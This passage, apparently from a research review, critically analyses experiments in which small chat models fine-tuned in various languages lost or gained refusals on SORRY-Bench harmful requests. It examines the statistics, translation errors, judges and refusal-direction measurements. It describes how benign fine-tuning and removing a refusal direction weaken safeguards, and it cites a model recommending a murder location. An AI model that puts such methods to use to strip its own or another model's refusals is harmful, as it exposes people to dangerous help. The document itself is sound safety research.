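| Portuguese requests, trained on Portuguese | 60.3 | 25.8 | 43.0 |
| Hindi requests, starting model | 16.6 | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Hindi requests, trained on Hindi | 42.0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |

Gemma-3-1B lost the most safety. Its compliance rose sharply on both tests after training on any language except Irish, which had by far the most mistranslated training examples. The Hindi-trained copy complied with 76.8% of the 440 requests, so even if it complied with all 200 of the milder ones, it must also have complied with at least 138 of the 240 about hate or crime. Training on English alone added 35 points, so most of the increase did not require another language.

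Training Llama-3.2-1B on any of the nine languages raised its compliance on the English test. English training added only 4 points, while Portuguese added 15 and Hindi added 16. When the model was tested in the language it was trained on, compliance nearly doubled in Portuguese but fell by 9 points in Hindi.

Most of these gaps between languages are too large to blame on chance. With the widest spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, two three-seed averages would differ by more than about 6 points by chance one time in twenty. Llama's gaps of 11 and 12 points between English and the other two languages are well above that, as is Gemma's 11-point gap between English and Hindi. Gemma's 6.5-point gap between English and Portuguese is borderline.

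By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell on both tests after training on each language except Chinese. It dropped to 4.8% on Hindi requests, but there is good evidence that the model had become worse at answering rather than safer.

Some of the printed examples show how far copies of one model can diverge. When asked in English for a discreet place in London to commit a murder, Llama-3.2-1B refused under all three seeds after English training but started recommending a place under all three after Chinese training. Hawkins and colleagues picked such examples for their contrast, so the examples don't show how common this divergence is.

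### Results for the three larger models

Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on the English test after English training, and training on other languages generally made it comply with fewer English requests. But compliance rose sharply in the training languages. The copy trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the starting model. A developer who tested that copy only in English would probably have missed this increase.

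Some of the fourfold rise could come from the model getting better at Portuguese. The starting models usually complied less in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have improved their answers in those languages. Xie and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. When they translated SORRY-Bench into French, seven of the eight chat models they tested complied slightly more often than in English, so those models did not seem to have trouble answering in a major European language. However, most of them were larger than Gemma-3-4B.

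Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful requests in English whatever the training language. When it was tested in the training language, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, the only four of the study's nine languages that Meta officially supports for Llama 3.2. The model may need a reasonable command of a language before fine-tuning in it can produce usable harmful answers. The smaller Llama only partly fits this explanation, since its compliance in Hindi fell.

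Qwen3-4B mostly became less compliant, like the smaller Qwen. Models in the same family drifted in the same direction more consistently in Qwen and Llama than in Gemma, where the two sizes moved in opposite directions on the English test.

### The claim that other languages amplify the effect

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning in another language usually amplifies the effect of fine-tuning in English. They mean this in both directions, so that where English training lowers compliance, another language often lowers it further. Their measure is the ratio of compliance after training to compliance before it:

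$$R(L,e) = \frac{C_{\text{after}}(L,e)}{C_{\text{before}}(e)}$$

In two-thirds of cases, a model had a higher ratio when trained and tested in another language than when trained and tested in English. That is 32 cases if the count covers all 48 pairings of six models with eight languages.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it compares cases that differ in both training language and test language. The main experiment tested English-trained copies only in English, so it has no English-trained control for the other test languages.

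Ratios also exaggerate changes that start from a low rate. Hindi training multiplied Gemma-3-1B's compliance with Hindi requests by 2.5, compared with 2.2 for English training and English requests, so the pair counts towards the two-thirds. But the rise was smaller in Hindi (25 percentage points) than in English (35). Of the six Portuguese and Hindi cases in the table above, three exceed English by ratio but only two in percentage points.

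A count of larger increases can't support the claim about decreases either. That claim depends on the Qwen models, and the smallest one's results on English requests are mixed. Hindi training lowered its compliance much further than English training did, but Portuguese training lowered it slightly less. Llama-3.2-1B's Hindi results don't fit amplification at all, because its compliance rose when it was trained and tested in English but fell when it was trained and tested in Hindi.

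The 48 cases are also not fully independent, because all eight languages for a given model share one English result. An unusually low English ratio would make all eight look like amplification. The English test gives a fairer comparison. On that test, the claim holds for Portuguese and Hindi in the smallest Gemma and Llama models, but it does not fit Gemma-3-4B, where English training had almost no effect to amplify.

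### Checking for loss of ability

A model might comply more because it has become more capable, or less because it has stopped working. The team checked for such changes by testing every copy on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU exam. Scores and compliance with English requests rose together in Gemma-3-1B and, less clearly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or improved.

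On this basis, Hawkins and colleagues describe safety as decoupled from capability. The results show that an exam score is a poor guide to safety, since safety can drift a lot while the score stays stable. They don't rule out a link between safety and capability within a particular model, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model still writes sensible answers.

Harmless requests provide a better check on whether the models had simply become better at answering English requests. The team used the same judge to count how many ordinary requests from a small AlpacaEval set each model fulfilled. Gemma-3-1B fulfilled about as many as before, although its compliance with harmful requests had risen sharply, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain its loss of safety. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer ordinary requests and more harmful ones, which also points to a real change in refusals.

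Qwen3-0.6B fulfilled fewer harmful and harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was collapsing. Qwen3-4B showed a similar but weaker pattern after training on Irish, Portuguese or Spanish. Because SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as refusal, a collapsing model gets a better safety score. The judge was trained on harmful requests, so its labels for harmless ones are probably less accurate, but that is unlikely to explain why the patterns in Gemma and Qwen differ so much.

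The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Perplexity on English text fell after one pass, and no copy stood out. On text in the training languages, only Irish produced consistent changes. Prediction improved in the Gemma and Qwen models and worsened in the Llama models.

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples made little consistent difference to the models' perplexity on text in most of the languages, so there is not much evidence that they became better at Hindi or Greek. The experiment is a good test of fine-tuning *in* a language, but teaching a model a language it barely knows, with hundreds of millions of tokens, could affect safety differently.

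### Longer training and the problem of broken answers

Three passes over the data gave much the same compliance on English requests as one pass, so most of the change had happened within the first thousand examples. In the training languages, three passes often produced lower compliance than one, particularly in Qwen3-0.6B, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to declining ability. They also tried five passes in a limited set of runs. Compliance frequently fell to zero in these runs, and they concluded that the models had collapsed.

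Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a similar rise and fall in harmfulness with English data alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 chat models on five harmless data sets, with four LoRA settings and five passes each. They tested every copy on 1,840 harmful requests, including all of SORRY-Bench. Safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then improved. By the end, only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than at the start. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B was safer.

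The contrast between Llama and Qwen in the smaller models therefore appears in a second study, with different data and a different judge, so it more likely comes from the models than from a peculiarity of Hawkins and colleagues' data. Five passes do not always ruin a model, since nearly all of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models kept improving in accuracy on the training task through all five, even with data sets of several thousand examples. The strong LoRA setting is a plausible reason for the collapse in Hawkins and colleagues' longer runs.

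Results from the later passes can still be misleading. Copies trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for detecting unsafe content, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, but SORRY-Bench's rules would count them all as refusals. A collapsed model can therefore look dangerous or very safe depending on the judge, which is a good reason not to read Qwen3-0.6B's 4.8% in Hindi as a sign of safety.

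The two kinds of judge can disagree about fluent answers too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge to score copies trained on Alpaca, which were unlikely to give incoherent answers, and the two sets of scores disagreed. They recommend choosing the training settings by how well the model learns its task, then measuring safety at those settings. Hawkins and colleagues instead fixed the settings in advance. The same settings may have been about right for one model and too strong for another, which would add to the differences between models.

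### Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters

Small models could be unusually fragile, so the team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen on the English and Hindi data. They used the gentler LoRA setting and tested the models in both languages. The Qwen models started with high compliance and became less compliant, by amounts that varied with the language. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more English requests after training on either dataset, but the increase was larger with the English data.

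This is the reverse of the result in Llama-3.2-1B, where Hindi did more damage than English under both LoRA settings. The larger Llama may be better at Hindi, so Hindi examples disturb it less. Fine-tuning may also do the most damage on requests in the training language, as Lyu and colleagues found for formats, with only the larger model stable enough for the pattern to appear. Two training languages and three models are too few to decide between these explanations, but the result counts against any simple rule that training in another language reduces safety more than training in English.

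### Work since June 2026

As of early October 2026, the experiment seemed to have no published replication or direct criticism. Replicating it would be fairly easy, since Hawkins and colleagues have released the training data and the translated requests. The most useful replication would give every copy the harmful requests in all nine languages and label unusable answers separately.

The closest later work, *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), addresses the related problem of choosing which multilingual examples to train on. Li, Song and colleagues developed a filter that scores each example by how closely the model's internal response to it resembles its response to unsafe examples. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on data from the multilingual Aya Dataset. Models trained on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores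 gave 26% to 49% fewer harmful answers, depending on the model, than those trained on randomly chosen examples.

Their study has no English control and does not compare the same content across languages, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hawkins and colleagues' results. But it shows how much the choice of examples can matter in larger models and multilingual data.

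## How much of the measured change is due to language

Training on English produced at least three-quarters as much safety drift as training on Portuguese or Hindi in the smallest Gemma model, but only about a quarter as much in the smallest Llama model. Both estimates depend on how hard the models were trained. With gentler training, the extra drift from Portuguese and Hindi shrank in both models, and in Gemma, Portuguese produced less drift than English.

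### Subtracting the English drift

Hawkins and colleagues give exact harmful compliance rates for their three smallest models after training on English, Portuguese and Hindi, under two LoRA settings. The stronger setting, used in their main experiment, has an α/r ratio of 8, and the gentler one has a ratio of 2. The drifts below are differences between those rates, in percentage points, and do not appear in the paper. They cover only harmful requests in English, so every copy of a model has the same starting rate. The last two columns show the Portuguese and Hindi drifts minus the English drift.

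| Model and setting | English drift | Portuguese drift | Hindi drift | Portuguese-specific effect | Hindi-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, stronger | 35.3 | 41.8 | 46.6 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, gentler | 13.9 | 6.6 | 14.6 | −7.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, stronger | 3.9 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gentler | 0.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, stronger | −13.4 | −10.7 | −46.7 | 2.7 | −33.3 |
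| Qwen3-0.6B, gentler | −16.4 | −14.6 | −37.2 | 1.8 | −20.8 |

Under the stronger setting, the language-specific effects in Gemma and Llama are similar, at 7 to 12 points. The shared effect, measured by training on English, differs much more, at 35 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama. Language therefore accounts for a small share of Gemma's drift and most of Llama's. That share depends as much on how easily any training disturbs the model as on the language.

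Under the gentler setting, Gemma's Portuguese-specific effect drops from 6.5 points to −7.3, and its Hindi-specific effect almost vanishes. Chance could explain either Portuguese figure on its own, but probably not the 13.8-point difference between them, which is about three standard errors even using the widest spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. Averaged over both languages in Gemma and Llama, the language-specific effect is about 10 points under the stronger setting and 2 under the gentler one.

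Gemma's results in the training languages suggest a reason for the reversal. After gentle training, the Portuguese copy's compliance rose by 24.8 points on Portuguese requests but only 6.6 on English ones. After stronger training, it rose by nearly the same amount on both, 42.6 and 41.8 points. Light training may mostly weaken refusals in the training language, and heavier training may then weaken them in English too. If so, an English test after light training would make the English copy look worst, because it is the only copy tested in its training language. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, also trained gently, fits this explanation, because its compliance with English requests rose more after English training than after Hindi training. Llama-3.2-1B does not fit, because gentle English training hardly affected its answers to English requests, while gentle Portuguese and Hindi training did.

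The choice of languages probably inflates Gemma's figures too. Hawkins and colleagues ran the gentler setting on only English, Hindi and Portuguese. They chose Hindi and Portuguese from the results of the main experiment, where Hindi had produced the highest compliance on English requests and Portuguese the highest in the training-language test. They apparently based this choice on Gemma-3-1B, the model with the most drift, which would make its Hindi-specific effect of 11.3 points the largest of the eight languages. Even if all eight had the same true effect, seed variation as wide as Fraser and colleagues saw would push the largest result about 3 points above the average. Llama's figures should be less inflated, because Hawkins and colleagues did not use its results to choose the languages.

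It isn't clear which setting is closer to ordinary practice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings to meet a capability goal, but Hawkins and colleagues chose neither setting that way. For Portuguese in Gemma, whether the language-specific effect is positive or negative depends on which setting is used.

### Why points are safer than ratios

The ratios Hawkins and colleagues use to compare languages can be misleading. In Gemma-3-1B, training and testing in Hindi gave a higher ratio than training and testing in English, but a smaller rise in points.

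The ranking by ratio also depends on whether one counts compliance or refusals, with Hindi looking worse on the first count and English on the second. Gemma's refusal rate on the Hindi requests fell from 83.4% before training to 58.0% afterwards, a relative drop of 30%. In English it fell from 69.8% to 34.5%, a relative drop of 51%. Percentage points avoid this problem because the change is the same size whichever one counts.

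Percentage-point changes can also mislead when starting rates differ. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the English requests before any training, so its rate could rise by at most 16.8 points. A low starting rate can also reflect a poor command of the language rather than firm refusals, and neither ratios nor point changes correct for that. Comparing copies of the same model on the English test largely avoids these problems because all the copies start from the same rate, so both measures rank the training languages in the same order.

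Some of the larger increases are large both as ratios and in points. Portuguese training raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with Portuguese requests 3.4-fold, or 42.6 points, a larger increase than English training produced on English requests. However, the two cases differ in both training language and test language.

### The missing test

To find out what Hindi training does to answers in Hindi, one needs to know how the English-trained copy answers the same Hindi requests. The main experiment did not include that test. These are the harmful compliance rates it provides for Gemma-3-1B under the stronger setting, in percent:

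| Training data | English requests | Portuguese requests | Hindi requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
| English | 65.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Portuguese | 72.0 | 60.3 | not tested |
| Hindi | 76.8 | not tested | 42.0 |

The Hindi-specific effect on Hindi requests is 42.0% minus the English-trained copy's compliance rate on those requests, which is missing from the end of the English row. If that rate were 20%, the effect would be 22 points, and most of the rise would be specific to Hindi training. If it were 45%, the effect would be −3 points.

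Some carry-over from English training seems likely. Portuguese and Hindi training both raised this model's compliance with English requests by more than 40 points, so the damage from those languages crossed into English. Hawkins and colleagues also cite earlier work by Poppi and colleagues suggesting that a model's safety properties may not depend on language. But how much carries over from English to Hindi is unknown, and the gentler runs show that the carry-over can be weak.

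The same comparison is missing for the fourfold rise in Gemma-3-4B's compliance with Portuguese requests. English training hardly changed the model's answers to English requests, but that doesn't show how English training would have affected its answers in Portuguese.

The appendix may contain the missing test for Hindi. Hawkins and colleagues evaluated their models with 8 to 14 billion parameters "in both English and Hindi". This could mean that every copy answered both sets of requests, or that each copy answered English requests and those in its own training language, as in the main experiment. The discussion of the results doesn't settle which, because it doesn't cover how an English-trained copy answered Hindi requests. It describes only one comparison in detail, Llama's on the English test.

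Anyone who has the fine-tuned models could fill the gap without further training. The six models, with three seeds each, yield 18 English-trained copies after one pass over the data. Testing each copy on the requests in the other eight languages would take 144 runs, compared with the more than 2,000 evaluations Hawkins and colleagues ran in all.

### Translation errors in the training data

A translated data set can differ from the original in more than its language. Native speakers reviewed about 100 training examples (10%) in each language and 100 of the fine-tuned models' answers after machine translation into English. They called a training example inaccurate if any part of it had the wrong meaning, and partly accurate if it had small errors such as an untranslated word. The table gives percentages and a score from 0 to 5 for how much data exists online in each language.

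| Language | Online data score | Training examples accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate | Answers accurately translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 87 | 12 | 1 | 91 |
| Spanish | 5 | 72 | 27 | 1 | 92 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 86 | 13 | 1 | 94 |
| Hindi | 4 | 79 | 20 | 1 | 99 |
| Danish | 3 | 81 | 17 | 2 | 95 |
| Greek | 3 | 76 | 22 | 2 | 92 |
| Tagalog | 3 | 59 | 39 | 2 | 74 |
| Irish | 2 | 57 | 26 | 17 | 74 |

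Mistranslation could well explain why Irish was the exception in Gemma-3-1B, but in that case the errors accompanied less drift. The Portuguese and Hindi data had an error rate of only 1%, so mistranslation is unlikely to have caused the 11- to 12-point effects in Llama-3.2-1B. Hawkins and colleagues found no clear link between translation accuracy and safety in languages other than Irish.

However, checking that a translation keeps the original's meaning would not catch every relevant change. A reviewer could easily accept a small change in wording or tone, and changes of this kind had large effects in the *Picky LLMs* experiments.

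The Hindi training data are especially likely to differ in tone from the English, because Hawkins and colleagues asked for everyday wording only in Hindi. Machine-translating the English examples into Portuguese or Hindi and back would be a useful extra control. If training on that version also did more damage than training on the original English, the cause would be the rewording that comes with translation.

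### Translated answers and the judge

The models' answers on the English test were not translated, so errors in translating answers matter only for the training-language tests and cannot have produced the language-specific effects in the first table. These errors are a minor concern for the Hindi test, where 99% of the sampled answers kept their meaning in translation.

The results for Irish and Tagalog are less certain because translation changed the meaning of a quarter of the sampled answers. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a rough translation usually still shows whether a model complied. That is plausible for a stock refusal, but less so for an answer that starts to help and then backs away. If every mistranslated answer were also mislabeled, the measured rate could be off by up to 26 percentage points, though the real error is probably much smaller.

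*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) provides some independent evidence. Its researchers had Gemma-3-27B judge answers both in the original language and in English translation. The results were close for most languages with moderate or plentiful online data, but differed somewhat for Zulu, the language with the least. The researchers suspect that translation from Zulu loses information. The task was to judge views on human rights, so the result applies only loosely to harmful requests.

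*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual research or for languages with little data. It found inconsistent results, too much trust in the judges, and widespread use of a single judge per study. Hawkins and colleagues also used one judge for compliance, though they had people check the translations it read.

### Broken answers and answers in the wrong language

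Qwen3-0.6B's Hindi-specific effect of −33 points is poor evidence that Hindi protects refusals, because the model appears to have collapsed. Collapse lowers the measured compliance rate, so it could hide a loss of safety in Gemma or Llama but could not easily create a false appearance of one.

Damage to Llama-3.2-1B's Hindi may have hidden a loss of safety. Hindi training with the stronger setting lowered the model's compliance with harmful Hindi requests from 23.0% to 13.7%, which looks like a gain in safety, but the heavier training may simply have made the model worse at Hindi. With the gentler setting, compliance rose slightly, to 25.3%. On English requests, the stronger training raised compliance by 16 points, so the model had not become generally more cautious.

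Some models also answered English requests in the language of their training data. A judge trained mainly on English answers could mislabel these, and this would affect some copies more than others, because a copy trained on English is unlikely to answer in another language. Hawkins and colleagues noticed the problem in a small number of answers, and less often in larger models, but do not give a count. Mislabelling could explain Llama's language-specific effects only if about 50 of the 440 answers were in the wrong language and wrongly labelled as compliant, which seems too many for an occasional fault.

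*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how often a model answers in the language of the prompt, alongside its harmful compliance rate. Researchers could do this for each copy, exclude answers that aren't in the prompt's language, and see whether the gap between languages remained.

### Unequal numbers of tokens

All the copies trained on the same number of examples, but not the same number of tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives token counts for the same 2,009 sentences in English and several Indian languages. Gemma-3-1B uses 1.24 tokens per English word and 1.39 per Hindi word, or about 1.1 times as many for Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B uses 1.24 and 2.67 (about 2.2 times as many), and Qwen3-8B uses 1.26 and 4.75 (about 3.8 times as many).

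The Llama and Qwen counts come from larger models than the ones in the first table, but models in a family often split text the same way. On 1,000 Nepali texts in Latin script, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B produced identical tokens. The ratios are still only a rough guide to the amount of training, because a sentence can have more words in Hindi than in English. Gubler (2026) warns in *Tokka-Bench* that counts per word are much more reliable for comparing models within one language than for comparing languages.

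More tokens could increase or decrease the amount of training. A Hindi example gives Llama more predictions to learn from, but the number of weight updates doesn't change if each update uses the same number of examples. Gubler notes that splitting the same content into more tokens reduces how much a model effectively learns at each step.

The results give little support to token counts as the main cause. Under the stronger setting, the Hindi-specific effect was 11.3 points in Gemma and 12.1 in Llama, although Hindi costs far more extra tokens in Llama. Within Llama, Portuguese had nearly the same effect as Hindi. Portuguese probably needs far fewer tokens than Hindi, judging by other Western European languages. (Gubler gives 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German in one recent OpenAI model.)

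Qwen is the exception. Hindi needs the most extra tokens there, and training on Hindi also lowered compliance much more than training on English or Portuguese did. Splitting Hindi into so many tokens may have made the data harder to learn and contributed to the collapse. An English control with the same number of tokens would help test this, although the English copy would then need more examples.

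### Whether rarer languages do more harm

Training on a rare language might disturb a model more, because the model has usually seen less text in that language. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether safety drift follows the amount of data online, using the scores in the table above and a 5 for English. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the ratio of compliance after training to compliance before it. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite, so it would be negative here if rare languages did the most harm.

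| Model | Tested in the training language | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Eleven of the twelve correlations are positive, so better-resourced languages tended to show larger relative rises in compliance. Only two are statistically significant by the usual standard, those for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B in the training-language test. Even these are somewhat uncertain, because each correlation is based on only nine languages and Llama's p-value of 0.005 is above the threshold of about 0.004 that the usual correction for multiple comparisons sets for twelve tests.

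The pattern does not show that rare languages are safer to train on. Irish and Tagalog, which have the worst training translations, are at the low end of the scale, and so are the languages whose answers were translated least accurately. A model that writes poor Irish will produce fewer usable harmful answers in Irish, and the judge will count the rest as refusals. Fluency is probably part of the explanation, because the correlation in Llama-3.2-1B falls from 0.84 to 0.16 when the same copies answer in English.

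The English test is a fairer check on whether rare languages do more damage, and its correlations are all weak or uncertain. Five of the six are positive, and the negative one is close to zero. The continued-pretraining results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also provided no evidence that rarer languages reduce safety more. However, none of the languages Hawkins and colleagues studied is as scarce online as Igbo.

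## What changes inside the model

Measurements inside the models have not so far revealed a mechanism of safety loss unique to language training. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, English training usually changed the internal representation of harmful requests more than training on the other languages did, yet the English-trained copies' compliance often changed the least. Studies of models without any further training suggest that refusals could be easier to lose in some languages because they may be weaker there to begin with.

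### Measuring a safety direction

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The hidden state of a prompt's last token matters most here, because the model uses it to choose the first word of the answer. A *safety direction* is the average of this hidden state over a set of harmful prompts minus its average over a set of harmless ones:

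$$v_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_\ell(x)$$

Here h_ℓ(x) is the hidden state of the last token of prompt x at layer ℓ. Strengthening the direction during generation tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply, so many papers call it the refusal direction.

After fine-tuning, researchers calculate the direction again and compare it with the original. They can measure the angle between the two, or subtract one from the other and measure the length of the difference:

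$$\Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\text{after}} - v_\ell^{\text{before}}$$

The length also registers a direction that has become stronger or weaker without turning.

The refusal direction also turns during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models for ten passes on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction turned in all three, most sharply during the first pass, and always changed strongly in the deeper layers. They then added a penalty for changing how far the training examples' hidden states extend along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the turning and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the tasks. This makes the turning a plausible cause of lost refusals, although the penalty may have helped partly by limiting how much the model changed overall.

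But a changed direction doesn't prove that a model has become less safe. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the direction also changes when developers turn a base model into a chat model, which is when most models learn to refuse.

### The English-trained copies moved furthest

Hawkins and colleagues calculated safety directions from 44 SORRY-Bench requests, one for each topic, and 44 harmless requests from AlpacaEval. They used the layer 80% of the way through each model because the difference from the starting model had usually reached or approached its maximum by that layer. They reduced each change to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They measured how far a copy moved as the distance calculated from those two numbers.

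English training moved copies the furthest in five of the six models. In both Llama models, the copies that moved least had the largest increases in compliance with harmful English requests, and the copies that moved further refused more. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, the copies that moved least became more likely to refuse, while those that moved further stayed closer to their original compliance. Distance and compliance had no consistent relationship in Qwen3-0.6B or in Gemma-3-1B, the model that lost the most safety.

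Hawkins and colleagues think English training changes a model a great deal but preserves the properties that matter for safety. Training in another language often changes the model less, but can leave it more uncertain when it receives an English request. The model's architecture then determines whether it complies or refuses.

If this explanation is right, language adaptation would weaken safety in a way that other fine-tuning does not. But the analysis did not measure uncertainty directly, for instance by comparing the probabilities of starting an answer and starting a refusal. The explanation also does not cover Gemma-3-1B, which had the largest change to explain.

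### Simpler explanations for the pattern

The English copies may have moved furthest because the test prompts were in English. Training on English requests should directly affect how a model represents other English requests. A Hindi-trained copy might have moved furthest on Hindi prompts, but the team used the same 88 English prompts for every copy.

The correlations could also depend heavily on English, because each one compares only nine training languages, and a single distant point among nine can produce a strong correlation. In the projections, the English-trained copies were consistently separate from the others. For Gemma-3-4B, English training barely changed compliance on the English test, whereas training in other languages generally lowered it. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than the difference between English and the other eight languages. Recalculating it without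 English would show whether distance predicts anything among those eight.

Distance also doesn't show which way a copy moved. Two copies can move equally far in opposite directions, with opposite effects on refusal. The projections suggest that direction varied with language, since the Irish copies followed a distinct path and the Spanish and Portuguese copies often ended up close together. The two numbers capture 65% to 78% of the variation. The part that controls refusals could be in the rest, because the method keeps the largest differences whether or not they affect behaviour.

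Hawkins and colleagues describe the distance as measured both from the starting model and from the origin of the projection. These may differ, because principal component analysis normally places the origin at the average of all the points, which would be somewhere among the fine-tuned copies. Unless the team corrected for this, a large distance would mean that a copy was unlike the others, and English would score highly just for being unlike the other eight languages.

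The safety direction is also a rough measure of refusal. Twenty of the 44 harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench's milder topics, which many models answer, so the direction partly reflects differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that are unrelated to refusal. It can also shift when only the model's representation of the harmless prompts changes.

*RefusalGuard* separates two changes that this measure combines. Fine-tuning may move harmful prompts out of the region of hidden states that leads to refusal, or it may change the region itself. One could distinguish the two by checking whether harmful prompts still fall inside the original region after training.

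Distances for the larger models would provide another test, but Hawkins and colleagues report them only for the six small models. Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant after English training than after Hindi training, the reverse of the result for the smallest Llama. If English training also moved it furthest, greater distance would go with more compliance, the opposite of the pattern in the small Llamas.

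For now, the results mainly show that the size of the internal change is a poor predictor of how much safety a model has lost. They are weak evidence that language training erodes safety through a separate mechanism.

### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, without further training. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common online, but 44% in six that are rare online (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The drop was largest in Qwen, from 86% to 29%, and smallest in Gemma,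 from 95% to 70%.

The team calculated one direction from the ten common languages and scored each prompt by how far its hidden state extends along it:

$$s(x) = h_\ell(x)^{\top} v$$

In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was true even in some cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. The information needed to tell the two apart was therefore often present even when the model did not refuse.

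Some of this separation could come from differences in subject or style, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. But the direction also affects behaviour, since removing it in the common languages cut refusals to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The effects were strongest from about a third of the way to just over halfway through the models, well before the layer that Hawkins and colleagues used.

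Harmful prompts in the rare languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range that usually leads to refusal. Adding the direction restored many refusals, although the rarer languages needed more of it. In the best version, a small classifier decided when to add it, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. The models then refused 67% of harmful requests in the six rare languages.

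The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model did not refuse, even with the direction added. Recognition still seems to fail in some cases, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

Ordinary English training can also leave a model that recognises harmful requests but doesn't refuse them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its harmful compliance rate from 0% to 60%. When they converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities, the signal for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Ten safety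 examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had lost its ability to recognise harm.

The researchers place the damage near the model's output, partly because copying in the final-layer state from before the fine-tuning restored 97% of the preference for refusal. That test is less informative than it sounds, because the model calculates its first word from the final-layer state. Replacing that state should therefore restore the preference wherever the damage began. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence that the damage is near the output. The same pattern in a Hindi-trained model would not indicate that Hindi had caused a special kind of damage.

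### What happens when the model then learns the language

Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that learning a language such as Swahili could affect a model's refusals in two opposing ways. As the model understands Swahili better, harmful Swahili prompts could score high enough that more of them trigger refusals, as may have happened in Sarasua and colleagues' Basque experiment. But fine-tuning could also lower those scores or make the model less likely to refuse prompts it recognizes as harmful, as it seems to do in English.

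The same disturbance could also reduce refusals more in Swahili than in English. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts follow a bell curve and the model refuses every prompt above a fixed threshold. A refusal rate of 88% in the common languages puts their average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the threshold, and a rate of 44% in the rare ones puts theirs about 0.15 below. If fine-tuning lowers all the scores by half a standard deviation, refusals fall by 13 points in the common languages, to 75%, and by 18 points in the rare ones, to 26%.

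This is only an illustration, but it shows how a larger loss in Swahili could occur without a language-specific effect. If training on English lowered the scores as much as training on Swahili, both copies would lose the same 18 points on Swahili requests.

### How far one refusal direction carries over

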